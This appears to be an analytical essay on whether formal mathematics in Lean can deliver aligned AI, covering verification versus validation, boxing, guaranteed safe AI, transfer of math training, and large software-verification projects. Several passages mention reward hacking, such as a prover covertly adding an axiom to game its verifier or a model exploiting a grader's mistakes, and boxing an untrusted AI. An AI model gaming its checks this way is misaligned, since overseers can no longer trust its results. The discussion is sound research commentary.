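A formal language would prevent the failures that vague instructions cause. But Rute's theorem had exactly one meaning, which was wrong, and a formal language cannot add what people forgot to write or had not realised they wanted. Even a model that interprets an instruction correctly might pursue some other goal that its training had reinforced.

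On its vision page, Math, Inc. goes further than Han did, predicting that formal mathematics will provide scaffolding for verified agents and ultimately for "superintelligence aligned by default". The page does not explain why alignment would follow, and under its own distinction, a solution can pass verification but fail validation.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes verification but fails validation, because the user wanted the original items back.

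Math, Inc. promises systems that will "continuously verify and validate themselves" with guarantees. This is plausible for verification. Validation, however, requires judgement from a person or another model, because it compares a formal text with what someone informally intended.

Tests can partly check a specification. GasStationManager had a language model translate 30 programming problems into Lean specifications, of which 17 had valid syntax. An automatic procedure proved that 10 of those agreed with the problems' existing test cases. A single test would also expose the empty-list program. However, tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, which is why people wanted proofs.

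### Boxing, and the user who can check

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, a research approach that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do, objected to Morph's promise of "trustless alignment". Dougherty wrote that Morph was describing "a boxing strategy, not alignment". Boxing means policing the boundary between an AI system and the world, whereas an aligned system would not need policing. Dougherty also wondered whether only people steeped in the subject would care about the distinction.

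The best reply available to Han is that for some purposes a model need not be trustworthy, because the user can check its output. A proof of a theorem is just as good if the model that wrote it was indifferent to the truth, or even hostile to the reader.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, extends this idea by having the kernel check the proof while a person checks that the formal statement matches the intended question. Checking the translation takes far less work than checking a proof. Most people cannot follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its statement is short. In a recent example, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with their originals instead of working through 249 pages.

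As Miranda acknowledges, the reader must still understand the definitions and assumptions behind the statements. The release in noze's example listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI agents had, at least initially, done the job that Miranda reserves for people.

The physicist Max Tegmark extends the idea from proofs to software. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes using powerful neural networks to write formally verified code, then deploying the code instead of the networks. If the specification is right, the user doesn't have to trust the network that wrote the code.

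Checking works when the output is a finished object and someone can say beforehand what would make it acceptable. Much of what people now ask AI agents to do doesn't meet these conditions. There is no complete specification for a good reply to an email, sound medical advice or a fair negotiation, and an agent that acts on its own may do damage before anyone examines the result.

Even an agent used only to write proofs takes other actions, such as running commands, that the kernel doesn't check. The proof file itself can also be unsafe, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles. Math, Inc. therefore instructs FormalQualBench users to check submissions with landrun, a tool that restricts what a program can reach on the computer.

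Some actions can be partially specified. For example, one can formally state, and sometimes prove, that an agent will never delete files outside a given folder. Proving that its actions will not harm anyone would require a formal definition of harm and a mathematical model of how the actions affect the world. Guaranteed safe AI, an approach Szegedy helped to propose, calls for both a safety specification and a world model. The proof would then be only as reliable as the world model, whose accuracy the kernel cannot check either.

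David Dalrymple, one of the approach's leading proponents, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) why he moved away from the formal-verification agenda. He still regards verified artefacts and the infrastructure for proofs as essential. But he no longer finds it plausible that the world will coordinate on using AI safely, so he thinks a great deal depends on whether the systems are aligned. He also worries that reinforcement learning can corrupt models by rewarding them for gaming their verifiers. A simple example would be a prover that earns its reward by covertly adding an axiom.

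## Whether training on formal mathematics transfers to other fields

Han's companies expect the training to be useful well beyond mathematics, which could happen in two ways. The first is transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. For example, a model that practises on Lean proofs might get better at chemistry or at planning a journey. Second, people could write problems from other fields as formal specifications and train models on them directly. The slogan "Solve math, solve everything" covers both, but they need different evidence.

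### Mathematics checked by its answers

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from math problems written in prose with known final answers, not from Lean. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other fields.

To find out why, the researchers trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. The other went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

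| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved all of these scores, though instruction following barely improved. Imitation helped with science and planning but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why the model lost other skills.

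This matters for Han because in his argument each proof serves as both a reward and training data. If the result holds for Lean, using proofs as a reward is safer. A model fine-tuned on millions of lines of another model's proofs would be trained like the imitating copy, and could get worse as an assistant even as it improves at proving theorems. Expert iteration falls in between, since the model learns from proofs it found itself. Developers can also mix proofs with other text early in training, which might avoid the damage.

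Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, tested mathematics as a first stage of training. They trained a small model on 10,000 worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics only. Finally, they trained it on a mixture of mathematics, science, code, logic puzzles, tables and exercises in predicting what a program does. Rewards were based on comparing the model's answers with known answers and, for code, on running tests.

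With the mathematics stage, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.29 on 16 benchmarks, compared with 57.68 without it. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.45 with the stage and 46.99 without it. Two of the benchmarks test mathematics, but leaving them out barely changes the gap for Qwen. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from the mathematics.

After the mathematics stage alone, the models were better at science and tables but worse at code and at predicting programs, and they still scored close to zero on logic puzzles. They recovered only when they trained on those subjects as well. Mathematics therefore seems to be good preparation for training in other fields but a poor substitute for it. The results for code also conflict with those of Huan and colleagues, whose larger model improved at programming after training on mathematics alone.

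Pang and colleagues mention earlier work in which models improved substantially even when the rewards were random. They suspect that models pick up useful habits from ordinary text, such as checking intermediate results and backing out of mistakes, and that practice in mathematics brings these habits out. If they are right, this is a problem for Han's argument, because the models would already have the habits. A flawless checker would then add little to this kind of transfer, and a library a hundred times the size of Mathlib might not add much either.

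A larger experiment also used no proof checker. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, had a language model write 248,748 graduate-level problems with answers such as equations and matrices. The model attempted each problem eight times, and they used the majority answer as the official one. The same model also graded the attempts of the models in training, because a conventional grading program was too brittle. The program failed, for instance, to recognise −4in and −4ni as the same answer.

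Four small models trained on these problems gained 12.31–25.47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Many of the training problems were about physics, so the gains are not purely transfer from mathematics. Still, the models improved without a proof checker verifying any answers. Broad improvement evidently doesn't require formal verification, though verification might increase it.

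### What Lean might add

There is a reasonable argument that training on formal mathematics would transfer, since a lucky guess doesn't pass the kernel's check. In *LeanReasoner* (2024), an early attempt to translate logic questions from English into Lean, GPT-4 usually chose the right answer on one set of questions, but most of its Lean proofs failed. It may have memorised some of the answers from its training data. A reward based on answers would have reinforced them anyway, while the kernel would have rejected the faulty proofs.

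Training in Lean may transfer poorly to other fields because Lean does some of the work that a model would have to do itself elsewhere. Commands such as `norm_num` carry out the arithmetic, and the kernel finds the mistakes. A model trained this way might learn to try something, read the error message and try again. This works very well for writing proofs but is of little use for a medical question, which produces no error message.

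Han's experiments at OpenAI measured gains in theorem proving, so they don't settle whether training on formal mathematics helps in other fields. The model he released at Morph offers more direct evidence. *Morph Prover v0 7B* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat assistant for Lean users, made by further training Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model. The assistant did better than Mistral 7B on AGIEval and MMLU, two broad collections of exam questions.

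One would expect this if formal training transferred, but it is weak evidence. The training data came from Morph's private synthetic-data pipeline and also included code, and the model was learning to hold conversations at the same time. Any of these could have raised the scores. The model card doesn't include the size of the increase or results from training without the formal material.

In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) list general reasoning among the benefits of autoformalization, but they offer little further evidence. They cite the experiment by Pang and colleagues, which did not use Lean. They also cite Emberson and Edelman (2026), who found that models that do well on mathematics benchmarks tend to do well on programming and other reasoning benchmarks. But a company that trains a bigger model on more data of every kind will usually improve all of these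 scores at once, so the correlation would exist even if training on mathematics had no effect on the other skills.

A proper test would train three identical copies of one model, using the same amount of computation for each. The first would train on problems checked by Lean, the second on the same problems checked by their final answers, and the third on something unrelated. Researchers would then compare the copies on tasks outside mathematics. Without the second copy, they could not tell whether a gain came from Lean's checking or from the mathematics.

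In *Scaling Past Informal AI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, suggested that the leading laboratories still weren't training their models to write Lean proofs directly and relied on informal ones. She runs a competitor and may not know. If she is right, the laboratories' models became broadly capable without much formal training, though such training could still improve them further, as Hong believes.

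### Mathematical skill and ordinary work

Among the newest models, a lead in mathematics does not always extend even to neighbouring fields. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability and also publishes separate scores by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap in software engineering is small, and GPT-6 Astra still had the highest overall score.

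Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index.

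These results make it hard to believe that solving mathematics has already solved everything. But they don't isolate the effect of formal training, because the models also differ in size, design and other training data, and none has an otherwise identical counterpart trained without Lean. Without their mathematical training, the models might have done worse on Epoch's tasks or just as well.

### Software that comes with a specification

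The idea that other fields can have their own formal specifications has much better support, at least for software. VERINA, a benchmark from 2025, consists of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3 completed 4.9% of its proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a related test in which nine models between them solved 25.4% of the tasks. Axiom's system has since proved 187 of the 189, according to Latent Space.

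Axiom first became known for solving all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Its success with programs is therefore some evidence that skill at proving theorems carries over to proving software correct, as one would expect if the two were "the same skill". The evidence is weak because Axiom may also have trained the system on proofs about programs.

Skill at writing programs carries over less reliably to proving them correct. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that on VeriContest, a benchmark of programming problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems but completed proofs for only 13.95%. To complete these proofs, the model must add notes to a finished program, including loop invariants, which are facts that remain true each time the program repeats a step. The paper's title suggests that the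 gap has since narrowed.

General-purpose models are also proving results much more advanced than classroom exercises. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7. Volunteers and researchers had been moving Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once, from an older proof language, Coq, to Lean. Aria proved all 72 lemmas in three files they had not yet moved.

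*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are written in Rocq (formerly Coq) and total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is nearly twice as many as the large public Lean projects and Mathlib combined, so formal training data need not come from mathematics or be written in Lean.

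The project worked partly because nobody had to write 123 specifications by hand. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes. The team automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash, whereas a fuzz test tries only a sample of inputs. While writing the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

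EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies only to 239 particular entry points into the libraries, running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. It also doesn't cover whether the libraries do their jobs correctly, so a library for reading documents could get every document wrong without ever crashing.

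Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a format for compressed data, does what the format requires. Engineers had published an exact description of zlib in 1996, but most software has no such description.

### When nobody has written the specification

As proofs get easier to produce, more of the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize some of the company's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that the proofs concern the AI's model of the software and the properties it chose to state. If that model of the software leaves something out, the real program can still fail.

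They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the remaining work being difficult. But Keles, who is very optimistic about the technology, also says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that learning that a system is "formally verified" doesn't give him much confidence in it.

AI may be able to write the specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write specifications for the 161 short programming problems in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. Up to 98.8% of the problems received arguably valid specifications, while the benchmark's own reference specifications had arguable errors in 80 of the 161. This is encouraging for Han because it suggests that agents can produce better translations than those in the existing benchmark.

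However, Sosso and colleagues also found problems with more than one defensible reading. An agent can write a good specification of one reading when the person who asked meant another. A more capable agent could notice the ambiguity and ask, which would help a great deal, but only if the person knows the answer.

Fields outside software often have much less existing formal work to build on. Min and colleagues point out that translating a single statement is easy only because a library such as Mathlib already defines the terms in it. In a field without such a library, most of the work is creating those definitions. Researchers spent about a year doing this for some derivations in chemical physics, a subject that, unlike most of biology, starts from equations.

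Suppose researchers want a drug that shrinks tumours without seriously harming patients. They could choose thresholds for "shrinks" and "seriously", and have the kernel check a proof that a dose meets them in a mathematical model of how cells respond. But, as with protein folding, only experiments can test whether the model is accurate. Trials on cells, animals and eventually people are slow and expensive, so biology would not provide the cheap, instant rewards that make mathematics attractive for training.

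Policy is easier in some ways. The rules for a housing benefit are already close to a computer program, and a proof could establish that no family loses money by earning more. But citizens disagree about whether the benefit is generous enough, and whoever writes the specification would have to choose an answer.

Everyday requests are hard to formalize because people often find out what they want only when they see what they get. Someone who wants a quiet hotel near the station can specify the dates, the price, the distance and even a noise limit in decibels, then see the hotel and realise they would rather have paid more to be by the river. A translator couldn't have formalized that preference because it didn't exist when they made the request.

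Carina Hong made a similar point on the podcast: "Humans are bad at specifying everything we want." She also said that anything people can specify can be proven, which is too strong. The continuum hypothesis is precisely specified, but Han's early work confirmed that the usual axioms can't settle it. For most practical purposes, though, she is right that specification is now the harder part.

As banks, factories and laboratories hand more of their work to software, more of what happens in them will probably follow explicit rules that a specification can capture. A defender of Han's programme could point to this trend, and it could make verified software very valuable. But putting an activity on a computer doesn't define success at it, so a love letter sent by email is no easier to specify than one on paper.

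AI developers can also train models on tasks like these by having a language model grade the answers. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for open-ended instructions that have no checkable answer, and it worked better than the usual method based on human preferences. Such a grader can make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. But it can already grade a hotel recommendation or a policy memo, which nobody has to formalize first.
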